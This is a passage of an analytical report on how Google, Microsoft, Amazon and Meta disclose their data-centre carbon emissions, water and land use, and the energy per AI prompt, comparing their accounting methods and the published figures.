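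The residual mix is the electricity left on a grid after subtracting the clean power that somebody has already claimed. Suppose a grid supplies 100 kWh, half from wind and half from gas at 400 grams per kWh, and emits 20 kg. One company buys all the wind certificates and reports zero for its 50 kWh. The other customers should count 400 grams for each kWh they use. If they use the grid average of 200 grams instead, they report 10 kg, and nobody reports the other 10 kg.

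Complete residual mixes exist only for Europe, and the Alphabet review warns that elsewhere two customers may count the same clean power. The companies also calculate emissions differently for electricity not covered by clean-power purchases. In the United States, Amazon uses a residual mix that subtracts only sales certified under one scheme, Green-e, while Microsoft uses the grid average. The same uncovered kilowatt-hour in Virginia can therefore have a different carbon figure depending on which company used it.

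Google's regional figures show how much renewable power lowers market-based emissions. In Asia Pacific, Google used 4.5 TWh on grids that emit about 500 grams per kWh, for a location-based total of 2.2 million tonnes. It had renewable power for only 0.7 TWh of that, so its market-based total was still 1.9 million tonnes. In North America, it had renewable power for 29 of its 32 TWh, and its market-based total was 0.8 million tonnes, compared with 11.7 million by location. The difference was proportionally larger for Microsoft in North America, which used 20.9 TWh and reported 6.3 million tonnes by location and 1,232 tonnes by market.

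Worldwide, Amazon's location-based Scope 2 emissions are 5.8 times its market-based ones. The ratio is 5.4 for Google and 4.4 for Microsoft. The three gaps total about 40 million tonnes, as much as UNU-INWEH attributes to all of AI in 2025. Microsoft's total emissions are higher than Google's with market-based Scope 2 but slightly lower with location-based Scope 2.

All three companies also say they matched 100% of their electricity with renewable energy, but none reports zero market-based emissions. Google, for example, counts renewable power bought anywhere in the world towards its 100%. A surplus in Texas can't reduce its market-based emissions in Singapore, however.

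### What the choice of method does to the trend

In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026), Google's sustainability chief, announced that the company had cut its operational emissions (Scope 1 plus market-based Scope 2) by 2% in 2025. Google's electricity use rose by 37% that year. Its location-based emissions rose by about a third, from the 11.3 million tonnes that Le Goff (2025) recorded for 2024 in *Not greenwashing, but still…* to 15.1 million. The increase is approximate because Google has since revised some of its 2024 figures. Google bought much more clean power, but the power stations on the grids it uses did not emit 2% less to supply it.

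By contrast, Microsoft's market-based Scope 2 emissions rose more than tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.7 million tonnes, while its electricity use grew by 24% and its location-based emissions by 21%. The company used to buy what it calls spot certificates, which come from existing plants under short-term deals and are sold separately from the electricity. It stopped in February 2025, having decided that long-term contracts do more for the climate, and left spot certificates out of its accounts for the whole fiscal year. Microsoft says in *Responsibly building the AI future* that Scope 2 rose from nearly 2% of its total emissions to 13%.

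That jump accounts for more than half of the 27% rise in Microsoft's total. With location-based figures for both years, the rise is 15%. So a large part of the apparent increase comes from Microsoft giving up a generous accounting method. S&P Global (2026) describes the old certificates as "non-additional", meaning that buying them does not lead anyone to build a new plant. A company with the same actual emissions as Microsoft would report a lower total if it still relied on them.

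Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the new figure either. Microsoft lists 34.5 TWh of matched renewable electricity, which leaves 2.5 TWh uncovered. Generating those 2.5 TWh would have to emit almost 1,100 grams per kWh to reach 2.7 million tonnes, more than most coal plants emit. Presumably some of the purchases count towards Microsoft's renewable targets without reducing its Scope 2 total, but the fact sheet does not give the amount.

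Le Goff, a law and technology researcher at Télécom Paris, considers location-based figures more accurate and market-based figures largely detached from physical reality. He is right about emissions from the grid, but the location-based method gives a company hardly any credit for paying for a new wind farm, because the farm only slightly changes a large grid's average emission rate. Location-based figures can also rely on old data. Microsoft's latest figures use 2022 emission factors for most countries outside North America and Europe. The location-based figure is a better starting point for someone who lives near a data centre and wants to know how its demand affects the grid, while the market-based figure is more useful for judging what the company has bought.

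The main table of Amazon's sustainability report gives only market-based Scope 2 emissions, 3.7 million tonnes. The location-based figure, 21.8 million tonnes, is in a footnote to the accountants' letter. It rose 39% in two years, from 15.7 million tonnes in the footnote to Amazon's statement for 2023. Google's location-based emissions work out at 348 grams per kWh and Microsoft's at 325. If Amazon's grids are similar, it used roughly 63 to 67 TWh in 2025, including warehouses and shops. Its grids would have to average more than 500 grams per kWh for it to have used less electricity than Google.

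### What the accountants checked

All three companies hired outside accountants, who gave limited assurance, a much lower standard than the reasonable assurance auditors give on a company's financial accounts. Deloitte and Ernst & Young questioned staff and looked for implausible numbers, and Deloitte also compared a selection of figures with the underlying records. Each firm then stated that it knew of no material change the figures needed. Both also warn that other acceptable methods could produce materially different numbers, so their assurance does not make the three companies' figures comparable.

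Deloitte did not check Microsoft's revisions to earlier years or its new list of data-centre sites. Amazon publishes a separate assurance statement for Scope 3, the largest part of its footprint. Apex, a verification firm, provided the 2024 statement, also at the limited level. Amazon has since raised its 2024 total from 68.25 million tonnes to 69.55 million. It has applied its updated method only back to 2022, so the 58% rise since 2019 compares figures from two versions of the method. The revision is about 2%, so the difference in method has little effect on the 58% figure, but it makes small changes less reliable.

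### AI's share, individual sites and leased buildings

None of the three companies reports how much of its electricity use or carbon emissions comes from AI. Google comes closest to isolating the electricity used by its data centres, which was 42.4 of the company's 43.6 TWh. According to S&P Global (2026), that is more than double what they used in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and AI is probably the main reason, although the total also includes Search, YouTube and cloud customers' software.

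Amazon does not report the electricity use and carbon emissions of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, separately from those of its parcel deliveries. For AWS it publishes ratios, including a power usage effectiveness of 1.14, which means that its data centres use 0.14 kWh on cooling and other overheads for every kWh of computing. That ratio can improve even while total electricity use doubles. AWS already calculates a carbon footprint for each cloud customer with a model that Apex has validated, so Amazon could presumably add these up and report a carbon total for AWS.

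An exact figure for AI would be harder to produce, but the companies could publish how much electricity their servers with AI chips use. That would miss the AI that runs on ordinary processors, but it would be much better than what outsiders have now.

Microsoft published a list of electricity use by site for the first time this year, which makes it possible to estimate some of the missing figures. Its data centres at Boydton, Virginia, used 3.1 TWh, an average draw of about 355 megawatts. Microsoft does not publish emissions for the site, but at its North American average of 300 grams per kWh they would be about 0.9 million tonnes, roughly 750 times the market-based total it reports for all of North America. Google reports water use by site, but electricity and emissions only for large regions such as North America.

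Microsoft's fact sheet lists only the data centres it owns, apart from very small ones, so people who live next to a leased data centre cannot find it there. The listed sites used 15.9 TWh, or 43% of Microsoft's electricity. The other 21 TWh went to leased data centres, offices, laboratories and the very small sites. Google's offices and other facilities used only 1.2 TWh. If Microsoft's use roughly as much, more than half of its electricity goes to leased data centres.

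The company totals include emissions from leased buildings, though not always under the same scope. Microsoft counts leased data centres in Scopes 1 and 2. For shared buildings, Google counts emissions from its servers' electricity in Scope 2, but those from the electricity for cooling and lighting in Scope 3, where they came to 0.56 million tonnes in 2025. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon's renewable-energy claim confirms that Amazon includes leased and shared data centres in its electricity use, but gives no separate figure for them. None of the three companies shows how much of its electricity it uses to serve AI developers that rent its servers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

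### Chips and buildings

Capital goods, which include the making of servers and the materials for new buildings, are the fastest-growing large source of emissions for Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon's emissions from capital goods rose by 43% in 2025, to 17 million tonnes, and Microsoft's by 44%, to 9 million. Google, citing business confidentiality, reports a combined 9 million tonnes for capital goods and the electricity its consumer devices use. It says the devices are not a material part of its Scope 3 emissions, so nearly all of the combined figure must come from servers and buildings. The combined figure is three times Google's market-based emissions from electricity.

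The Greenhouse Gas Protocol tells companies to count all the emissions from making a capital good in the year they acquire it, whereas financial accounts spread the cost of a server over several years of use. A company's reported capital-goods emissions therefore rise while it is building and fall when it stops, even if the new servers are running at full capacity. This also makes it hard to work out the emissions from a year of AI. If everything Amazon bought lasted four years, spreading its capital-goods emissions from 2022 to 2025 over that lifetime would give 12.3 million tonnes for 2025, compared with the 17 million it reported. Buildings last much longer, but Amazon does not separate them from servers, so readers can't make a better calculation.

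These figures are also less certain than the ones for electricity, because nobody directly measures the carbon emitted in making a chip. Companies combine models of typical components with supplier data and, where they have neither, estimate emissions from their spending. Microsoft says it used supplier data in calculating 78% of its capital-goods emissions, while Google's figure is about 7%. The two may define supplier data differently, but the gap is wide enough to make a direct comparison of their chip emissions unwise.

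Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) also reports that the company avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in its own operations and supply chain, and that nine of its products helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes. The first figure is three times Google's reported footprint. Google calculated it by comparing its actual emissions with a scenario in which it had taken no action to reduce them, such as buying clean energy or making its hardware more efficient. No company would run its data centres that way, so the figure depends heavily on the scenario, and readers should not subtract it from any emissions total.

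Le Goff objected to an earlier version of the second claim. Google had said its products saved 26 million tonnes, of which 15 million came from helping developers choose sites for renewable energy, a figure based on interviews with partners. He also points out that neither Google nor Microsoft reports the emissions AI adds elsewhere, for instance when oil companies use it to find more oil. He thinks these belong in Scope 3. The rules are usually read as covering the energy a product uses, not everything a customer does with it. The omission is therefore probably legitimate, though it is harder to defend when the same company advertises the savings.

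### De Vries-Gao's ranking and the case for holding back

Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who founded the website Digiconomist, compared the four companies on transparency for Axios in July 2026. He ranked Meta first and Amazon last, and called Google and Microsoft a "toss-up" for second. The ranking covers only how much the companies publish. No company leads on every measure of performance.

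De Vries-Gao thinks Google and Meta publish the best information on energy efficiency. Meta is the only one of the four companies to report the water used to generate its electricity. He called Microsoft's new site list a significant improvement. Amazon came last because it publishes the fewest measures and leaves out its electricity use.

Amazon's place in de Vries-Gao's comparison is hard to dispute. On electricity and carbon alone, Microsoft arguably belongs ahead of Google because it gives six years of figures by both Scope 2 methods, lists the source of each emission factor and breaks its electricity down by site. Google does report a total for its data centres, including leased ones, which Microsoft does not. Meta's lead partly reflects its reporting on water, and its figures were the oldest of the four companies' when de Vries-Gao compared them.

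The companies' main reason for withholding data is competition. Boris Gamazaychikov, co-founder of the advisory firm Sustainable AI Group, told Axios that they are reluctant to share much while they compete so closely and answer to shareholders. Rivals could learn from detailed figures how much computing a company has, how fast it is growing and perhaps what it pays to run a model. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a single new site's electricity use every week, but a weak defence of Amazon's failure to publish its total electricity use. Google and Microsoft publish theirs, and Amazon itself advertises that it added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the last quarter of 2025.

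Axios found no law that requires companies to publish many of these AI-related figures, and no common standard for the ones they do release. Before the UN announced its initiative, Hurst told Axios that every company building data centres should disclose its environmental footprint, and that Amazon would love "one holistic interoperable standard". A standard would help, but Amazon could total its own electricity use without one.

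In Computer Weekly's *How AI and the Trump administration are fuelling ‘quiet quitting’*, Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, said that collecting the data takes two to three years and requires many departments to cooperate. The largest companies have already done most of that work, so the effort involved is a better excuse for smaller operators.

Google's critics complain more about where the company puts its data than about missing data. The Kairos Fellowship, an American advocacy group, accused Google of emphasising favourable numbers in its 2025 report and leaving the rest in an appendix. Google replied that it follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and has its emissions independently assured. Both claims are true. Le Goff similarly concluded that Google and Microsoft follow the rules, but that under those rules they can lead with the best-looking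 figure, and finding the others takes time and training.

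## What the companies report on water and land

Companies report their water use less consistently than their carbon emissions. One company may count all the water it takes from the local supply, while another counts only the part that evaporates. Most also leave out the water that power stations use to generate their electricity.

### How a data centre uses water

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, which the data centre has to remove. The simplest way is to blow outside air past the servers, and Amazon does this about 90% of the time. When outside air is warmer than about 29°C, Amazon draws it through a wet pad, where evaporating water cools it by five to ten degrees. Many other data centres evaporate water in cooling towers.

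Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 0.68 kWh of heat, so a data centre that removed all its heat this way would lose roughly 1.5 litres for every kWh it used. Chillers, which work like large air conditioners, can avoid that loss. But according to Amazon, they typically need 25 to 35% more electricity, often on hot days when demand for cooling is high elsewhere too.

Generating that extra electricity also takes water. For each kWh a data centre uses in a hot hour, chillers would save up to 1.5 litres on site but need another 0.25 to 0.35 kWh. UNU-INWEH's factors imply that generating American electricity consumes 3.4 to 5.6 litres per kWh, so power stations would consume about 0.9 to 2 litres to supply the chillers. Total water use may hardly change, but moving it from a desert city to a power station on a large river can still be worthwhile.

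AI chips produce so much heat in a small space that developers increasingly use closed-loop cooling, in which a liquid circulates through sealed pipes and metal plates on the chips. The loop loses little liquid, but the heat still has to leave the building, and some operators evaporate water to remove it. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, told Latitude Media that Google has piped liquid directly to chips for more than a decade, yet most of its data centres use evaporative or air cooling. Microsoft says its closed-loop design needs about as much water as a restaurant, but HotHardware reported that only its Fairwater data centre and some identical sites under construction have it.

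Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. Google withdrew 55.6 billion litres in 2025, discharged 14.5 billion and consumed 41.1 billion, according to the metrics Ernst & Young reviewed. A water company needs to know the withdrawal because it has to supply all of it, while consumption better measures what the area loses.

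### Measuring water efficiency

The usual measure of efficiency is water usage effectiveness (WUE), which the Green Grid, a trade group, developed 15 years ago:

WUE = litres of water consumed on site ÷ kWh used by the computing equipment

Servers that draw a steady 100 megawatts use 876 million kWh a year. If the site consumes 438 million litres of water in that time, its water usage effectiveness (WUE) is 0.5 litres per kWh. A lower number is better, but the formula leaves out the electricity used for cooling. A company that replaces evaporative cooling with chillers will therefore improve its WUE even if its electricity use rises.

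Amazon reports a WUE of 0.12 for 2025, down from 0.25 in 2021. It counts water withdrawn rather than water consumed, according to a footnote in its *Water stewardship*. This is stricter, since a site can't consume more water than it withdraws.

The same footnote explains Amazon's claim to be seven times better than an industry average of 0.84 litres per kWh. Amazon started from an estimate by Alex de Vries-Gao, the researcher who ranked the companies on transparency, that data centres consume 0.56 litres per kWh. It then assumed that data centres drain their cooling water once minerals have built up to three times the original concentration. Of every three litres withdrawn, two evaporate and one is drained, so 0.56 litres consumed becomes 0.84 withdrawn. The conversion is reasonable for cooling towers, but it adds an assumption to a figure that was already an estimate.

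### The companies' totals

The table converts the companies' latest available totals to litres. The WUE figures for Microsoft and Meta come from a comparison by Amazon that Techzine reported, and Meta's older consumption figure comes from Latitude Media.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 | Year to June 2025 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Coverage | Whole company | Whole company | Data centres | Data centres |
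| Withdrawn (billion litres) | 55.6 | 13.3 | 9.5 | – |
| Consumed (billion litres) | 41.1 | 8.2 | – | 2.9 |
| WUE (litres per kWh) | none published | 0.27 | 0.12 | about 0.20 |
| Reports water used for its electricity | No | No | No | Yes |

Google consumed five times as much water as Microsoft, although it used only 18% more electricity. Its water consumption rose by 34% in 2025. According to TechRadar, Amazon's comparison gives Google a WUE of 1.15 litres per kWh. Google's own figures give a similar result. Its data centres used 42.4 TWh, of which about 38.9 TWh went to computing. Dividing its water consumption by the computing figure gives 1.06 litres per kWh, which is slightly too high because the water total includes offices. De Vries-Gao also estimates, from Google's data, that Google would rank last of the four companies.

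Amazon published its water withdrawals for the first time on 10 June 2026, two weeks before Guterres spoke, as Trellis reported. In principle, readers can use them to estimate the electricity use that Amazon does not publish. Dividing 9.5 billion litres by Amazon's water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 0.12 litres per kWh gives 79 TWh for computing, or about 90 TWh with cooling and other overheads, far more than the 63 to 67 TWh suggested by its emissions. The most likely explanation is that the two water figures cover different buildings. The total covers all the data centres Amazon uses, while an Amazon Web Services (2026) fact sheet for California says WUE covers those it operates. If the leased buildings use more water per kWh, this calculation overstates Amazon's electricity use.

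Microsoft's water consumption totals are partly estimates. Most of its sites don't meter waste water, so the company calculates much of its data centres' consumption from efficiency ratios. In 2025, Le Goff noticed that Microsoft's reported consumption had fallen from almost 8 billion litres to almost 6 billion in a year because the company had changed its method. Microsoft has since applied the new method to earlier years and added some water it had missed. The revised figures show consumption rising by 15%, from 5.8 to 6.7 billion litres, and then by 22%, to 8.2 billion.

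### Figures for individual sites

Microsoft's new site list, which excludes leased data centres, gives water withdrawals as well as electricity use. The listed sites withdrew 4.7 billion litres, or 36% of the company's total. The table shows seven of the 29 locations. Its last column divides water withdrawals by all the electricity a site used, so the results are slightly lower than a WUE based on withdrawals would be.

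| Location | Electricity (TWh) | Water withdrawn (million litres) | Share not of drinking quality | Litres per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quincy, Washington | 1.38 | 1,292 | 74% | 0.94 |
| Phoenix, Arizona | 0.95 | 981 | none | 1.03 |
| Singapore | 0.34 | 423 | 99% | 1.25 |
| San Antonio, Texas | 1.44 | 420 | 79% | 0.29 |
| Boydton, Virginia | 3.11 | 362 | none | 0.12 |
| Hollands Kroon, Netherlands | 1.29 | 46 | none | 0.04 |
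| Dublin, Ireland | 1.31 | 18 | none | 0.01 |

Microsoft's data centres in Phoenix, a desert city, took about 75 times as much water per kWh as those in Dublin, and all of it was drinking water. Those in Singapore used even more per kWh, but almost none of it was drinking water. Farmers in Middenmeer, which is part of Hollands Kroon, objected to the 84 million litres that Microsoft consumed there in 2021. Withdrawals there are now down to 46 million litres, which a company total would not show.

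Google does not publish a company-wide WUE because, according to Axios, it says a global average would hide how it adapts cooling to local risk. Google says that it uses water cooling only where the local supply is healthy, and otherwise uses air cooling or recycled water. Microsoft's figures support the point about averages, since its sites average 0.3 litres per kWh, which does not match the figure for Phoenix or Dublin. But the weakness of averages is a reason to publish WUE for each site, and outsiders cannot calculate that for Google because it reports water use by site but not electricity use.

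Google withdrew 5.3 billion litres of water at Winschoten in the Netherlands, according to figures from the company's environmental report cited by Cardinal News (2026). That is more than 100 times what Microsoft took at Hollands Kroon. Without electricity figures for both sites, readers can't tell how much of the difference comes from the size of the sites and how much from their cooling.

Google began publishing water use by site in late 2022, under some pressure. In 2021 the city of The Dalles, Oregon, had sued the newspaper *The Oregonian* to avoid releasing records of Google's water use there. In the settlement, the city and Google agreed to disclose the figure every year. Google's data centres in The Dalles consumed about 2.1 billion litres in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's total, according to *Thirst for Data* (2026), a University of Colorado report on state responses to data centres'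 water use. The Dalles accounted for only 5% of Google's worldwide consumption.

### A dispute over a planned site in Virginia

People can't tell from annual figures for existing sites how much water a new one will use. Google plans a data-centre campus in Botetourt County, Virginia, and in 2026 a local news outlet, the Roanoke Rambler, sued the water authority for records of how much water the campus would need. According to the records, officials had agreed to supply up to 2 million gallons (7.6 million litres) a day by January 2028, which could rise to 8 million gallons a day if Google expanded.

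Dwayne Yancey, the founding editor of Cardinal News, compared the agreement with Google's published site figures. Using two million gallons every day would total 730 million a year and make Botetourt Google's eighth-largest site in the world by water use. It would use about twice as much as Bristow, currently Google's largest water user in Virginia. Yancey discloses that Google is a donor to Cardinal News.

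Townsend told Latitude Media that this kind of calculation is a "peak capacity fallacy" because it assumes a data centre always uses its agreed maximum, which has to cover a fire or the hottest day of the year. He said Google treats development agreements as proprietary because they contain design specifications.

Townsend is right that the maximum is a poor forecast of annual use. It still matters to residents because the authority must be able to supply that much water when Google asks for it. According to Cardinal News, the Roanoke Valley would still use less water than it did 20 years ago if Google took 2 million gallons a day, but it would need new sources if Google took 8 million.

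Google could support Townsend's argument by publishing the agreed maximum alongside actual use at each existing site. If its data centres usually take a third of their maximum, for example, people in Botetourt could reasonably forecast use there. A developer could also publish its expected annual and highest daily use before a county votes on a project, without revealing how the building works.

### Water-stressed areas and replenishment

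Microsoft reports that half of its water withdrawals and 48% of its consumption are in areas with high or extremely high water stress, according to the World Resources Institute's Aqueduct tool. Google reports that 87% of its freshwater withdrawals in 2025 came from sources at low or medium risk, which leaves 13% from high-risk sources. Le Goff said that 28% of Google's withdrawals in 2024 were in areas of medium or high stress. Grouping medium with low or with high makes the same kind of data look much better or worse, so publishing all three categories separately would be clearer. Amazon gives no comparable share on its main water pages.

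All four companies have promised to replenish more water than they use. Replenishment means paying for projects such as fixing leaking pipes, restoring wetlands or improving irrigation, and counting the water saved or returned. Brandt reported that Google replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78% of the fresh water it consumed. Its target is 120% by 2030. In 2024 it replenished about 4.5 billion gallons, or 64%, according to Axios' *Google pushes water standards amid data center backlash* (2026). Amazon reached 75% in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier.

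Microsoft's site list shows why a global percentage can mislead. Projects linked to the listed locations replenished 6.2 billion litres, more than the data centres there withdrew. But 2.7 billion litres went to Phoenix and 1.1 billion to Querétaro, Mexico, where the data centres withdrew only 19 million. Quincy, Washington, got back 64% of what Microsoft withdrew there, and Boydton and Dublin had received nothing yet. Microsoft argues that not every location needs replenishment, and it is probably right about rainy places. But extra water in Querétaro doesn't help Quincy, so companies should report replenishment and withdrawals together for each river basin.

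Google and Amazon also compare data centres' water use with that of American lawns. Amazon points out that lawns and gardens use about 3.3 trillion gallons a year, over 1,300 times what its data centres withdraw. The comparison is a fair answer to claims that data centres are using up the country's water, but not to the concerns of a town that supplies 40% of its water to one company. It also includes only the water data centres use on site.

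### The water used to generate electricity

De Vries-Gao calculated from Meta's 2025 disclosures that the company's indirect water use, the water needed to generate its electricity, was about 24 times the amount used at its data centres. He told Axios that nobody knows whether the ratio is typical, because the other companies don't publish comparable figures.

The ratio is so high partly because Meta uses little water on site. It uses 0.20 litres per kWh there, so 24 times as much is 4.8 litres per kWh of indirect use, which is within the range that UNU-INWEH's factors imply for American electricity. With the same power supply, a company with Google's on-site use would have a ratio of about 5, and one with Amazon's would have a ratio of 40. The company that uses water most efficiently on site would have the worst ratio, so publishing indirect water use in litres is more useful.

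Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres across the United States consumed 17 billion gallons of water directly in 2023 and about 200 billion indirectly. The laboratory cautioned that it lacked data from individual sites. The direct use was equivalent to about 0.5% of the water used on American lawns and gardens, and including indirect use raises the figure to 6 or 7%.

Google and Microsoft publish enough about their electricity use to allow a rough estimate of the water needed to generate it. At the American rate of water use per unit of electricity, generating the 32 TWh Google used in North America would have taken between 109 and 179 billion litres, around three or four times what Google consumed on site worldwide. Microsoft's 20.9 TWh in North America would have taken 71 to 117 billion litres, or 9 to 14 times its worldwide consumption on site.

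Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group in California, told Axios it was "probably not totally fair" to hold technology companies accountable for the water used to generate their electricity. There are good reasons for his doubt. A power company chooses how to cool its plant, and a data centre on the grid cannot choose which plant supplies it. Estimates of this water use also depend heavily on how researchers attribute evaporation from reservoirs. And water use at a distant power station is no guide to the supply in the town where the data centre is.

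But companies already accept responsibility for the carbon emitted to generate the electricity they buy, which they report as Scope 2 emissions. Their demand for electricity also helps cause the water use at power stations. Reporting only on-site use rewards a company for installing chillers that move its water use to a power station. Gleick himself called the question legitimate and said that counting indirect water use would speed up the move to renewable sources that need little water.

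There is a stronger case for asking companies to disclose their water use than for blaming them for it. A company could report direct and indirect water use separately to avoid confusion, and give the location and water-use factor it used for each grid. It should base its main indirect figure on the local grid, because if it could subtract wind certificates from elsewhere, the figure could fall to nearly zero while local power stations evaporated as much water as before.

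### Land

Guterres's request for land footprints has had the least effect on company reporting so far. The land needed to supply a data centre's electricity is usually much larger than the site. At UNU-INWEH's world-average factor, a campus that uses 1 TWh a year needs about 15 km² for its electricity, even if the campus covers only one or two.

The land section of Microsoft's fact sheet reports neither of these areas. It reports 16,266 acres (66 km²) that the company has paid conservation groups to protect, three-quarters of it in Belize. Microsoft calculates the acreage by dividing its contribution by the cost per acre. Generating the 37 TWh Microsoft used would take about 570 km² of land at the world-average factor, though less on American grids. The metrics that Ernst & Young reviewed for Google's parent company cover emissions, energy and water but not land, and Axios's comparison of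 the four companies includes no land figures.

A useful disclosure would start by listing, for each site, how much land the company owns, how much it has built on or paved, how much it is holding for expansion, and whether the land was previously farmland, forest or an old industrial site. Residents could check most of this themselves.

For electricity, a company would report the land used to generate it, by type of power plant and region, and say whether the figures are based on the local grid or the company's own power contracts. It would separate land that a plant occupies completely from land that people can still farm, and new plants built for its contracts from existing ones. It would also list protected land separately, since protecting a forest in Belize does not reduce the area that a campus occupies in Virginia.

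Companies would find it hard to argue that the size of a site is a trade secret, because it is visible in satellite images. Epoch AI, a research group, uses such images to track large data centres. In July 2026 it reported that a third building was operating at one of Google's sites in Council Bluffs, Iowa. It also counted seven new cooling towers and said that cleared ground to the southwest seemed to be for two more buildings.

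## Figures for single AI models and prompts

Guterres asked companies for the footprints of their AI "systems", but company and site totals do not show how much one model or chatbot uses. For that, outsiders rely on a few figures for single requests. OpenAI, the French developer Mistral AI and Google each published one in the summer of 2025. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 energy estimates begun in late October 2026, lists no other company that has disclosed such a figure, but it is a selection and may omit some disclosures.

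The usual unit for a single request is the watt-hour (Wh), a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour. A 10-watt LED bulb uses 1 Wh in six minutes.

### How Google calculated its figure

Google gave by far the fullest account of its energy measurements. For Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, the starting point was the power supplied to the machines that run the Gemini assistant. The researchers, all at Google, added up the energy over a day or longer and divided it by the number of prompts in that time. They put the median text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 Wh:

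- AI chips at work: 0.14 Wh
- Ordinary processors and memory in the same computers: 0.06 Wh
- Machines on standby for surges and breakdowns: 0.02 Wh
- Cooling and other overheads of the building: 0.02 Wh

Many earlier tests measured only the chips' energy use. When Elsworth and colleagues did the same and looked only at the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. Google could have published either number for the same service. Both leave out training, data storage, the network outside the data centre and the user's phone or laptop.

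The carbon and water figures are calculated from energy use. Google multiplied 0.24 Wh by its market-based rate of 94 grams of CO2e per kWh, which gives 0.023 grams, then added 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware, and published the total as 0.03 grams. Google's location-based rate of 345 grams per kWh would have given a total of about 0.09 grams, three times as much.

To estimate water use, Google left out the building overhead and multiplied the remaining 0.22 Wh by 1.15 litres per kWh, the rate Amazon also used for Google when comparing the companies. The result is 0.26 millilitres, or five drops, and includes only water that evaporates at the data centre. According to UNU-INWEH's factors, generating the electricity on American grids would take another 0.8 to 1.3 millilitres. This would bring the total to four to six times the published figure, though still no more than a third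 of a teaspoon.

To calculate its median, Google works out the average energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that serves the middle prompt. Elsworth and colleagues chose this method because a few very demanding prompts would distort an overall average. The median is a sensible way to describe a typical prompt, but multiplying it by the number of prompts does not give total energy use. For example, if 90 of every 100 prompts used 0.24 Wh each and the other ten used 5 Wh each, the median would be 0.24 Wh and the average 0.72 Wh.

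The definition also affects the trend. According to the study, energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. The researchers attribute a 23-fold gain to better models and a 1.4-fold gain to keeping machines busier. But a company that moves most of its users from a large model to a small one will lower this median even if the large model becomes no more efficient. Google lists smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, among the reasons for the fall. Switching to a smaller model is still a real saving if it does the job equally well.

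### What OpenAI and Mistral AI disclosed

OpenAI's figure comes from a single remark in a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" and 0.000085 gallons of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not say which model he meant, how long the query was or what equipment he counted. The water figure works out at just under one litre per kWh, which is plausible for data-centre cooling but much too low to include the water used to generate American electricity.

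Mistral AI commissioned a life-cycle assessment, a study that follows a product from manufacture to use. The company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that the Large 2 model caused 20,400 tonnes of CO2e and consumed 281 million litres of water over training and 18 months of use. It also gives figures for one answer of 400 tokens, which are pieces of text that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word.

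| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Gemini | ChatGPT | Le Chat |
| Unit | Median text prompt | "Average query" | 400-token answer |
| Energy (Wh) | 0.24 | 0.34 | not published |
| Carbon (grams CO2e) | 0.03 | not published | 1.14 |
| Water (millilitres) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 45 |
| Carbon method | Market-based | – | Location-based |
| Making the hardware | In carbon only | Not stated | In carbon and water |
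| Total for the service | No | No | Only combined with training |

Much of the gap between the Mistral AI and Google figures in the table comes from differences in accounting. An answer from Mistral AI appears to emit nearly 40 times as much carbon as one from Google and use over 170 times as much water. Using location-based emissions for Google shrinks the carbon gap to about 12-fold, and adding the water used to generate Google's electricity cuts the water gap to between 28- and 42-fold. A larger model, longer answers, less efficient servers or the water used in making chips could account for the rest, but the companies have not published enough to separate these factors. Mistral AI found that, for the same amount of text, a model's footprint rises roughly in proportion to its size.

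Sasha Luccioni and Theo Alves da Costa compared the three disclosures in Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025). They gave Mistral AI a B, Google a B-minus and OpenAI a D, and concluded that readers cannot use the numbers to compare the companies. They also criticized Google for not explaining its median query. This criticism is only partly fair because Google explains how it finds the median, though it does not publish the length of the prompt or the answer.

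### Training figures for single models

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. OpenAI reported chip time rather than energy, but an H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the chips would have used at most 1.5 GWh (million kWh). Other server parts and cooling, in the proportions Google found, would bring the total to a little over 2 GWh. ChatGPT would use that much in about three days, based on Altman's figure for energy per prompt and UNU-INWEH's estimate of 2.5 billion prompts a day.

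Gpt-oss-120b is a fairly small model. UNU-INWEH cites estimates of 50 to 70 GWh for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 100 GWh for a model like GPT-5. Even an exact figure for a training run would leave out most of the computing that goes into developing a model. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while research and development took 64.5%.

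The split between training and use also depends on how popular a model is. UNU-INWEH attributes 80 to 90% of AI's energy use to inference, the use of trained models. According to Hugging Face, Mistral AI has said that training caused 95% of Large 2's life-cycle emissions. Both figures can be right if Large 2 had been used relatively little. If the other 5% came from answers that emitted 1.14 grams each, Large 2 had produced only about 900 million answers, which ChatGPT would produce in less than nine hours.

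### Independent measurements

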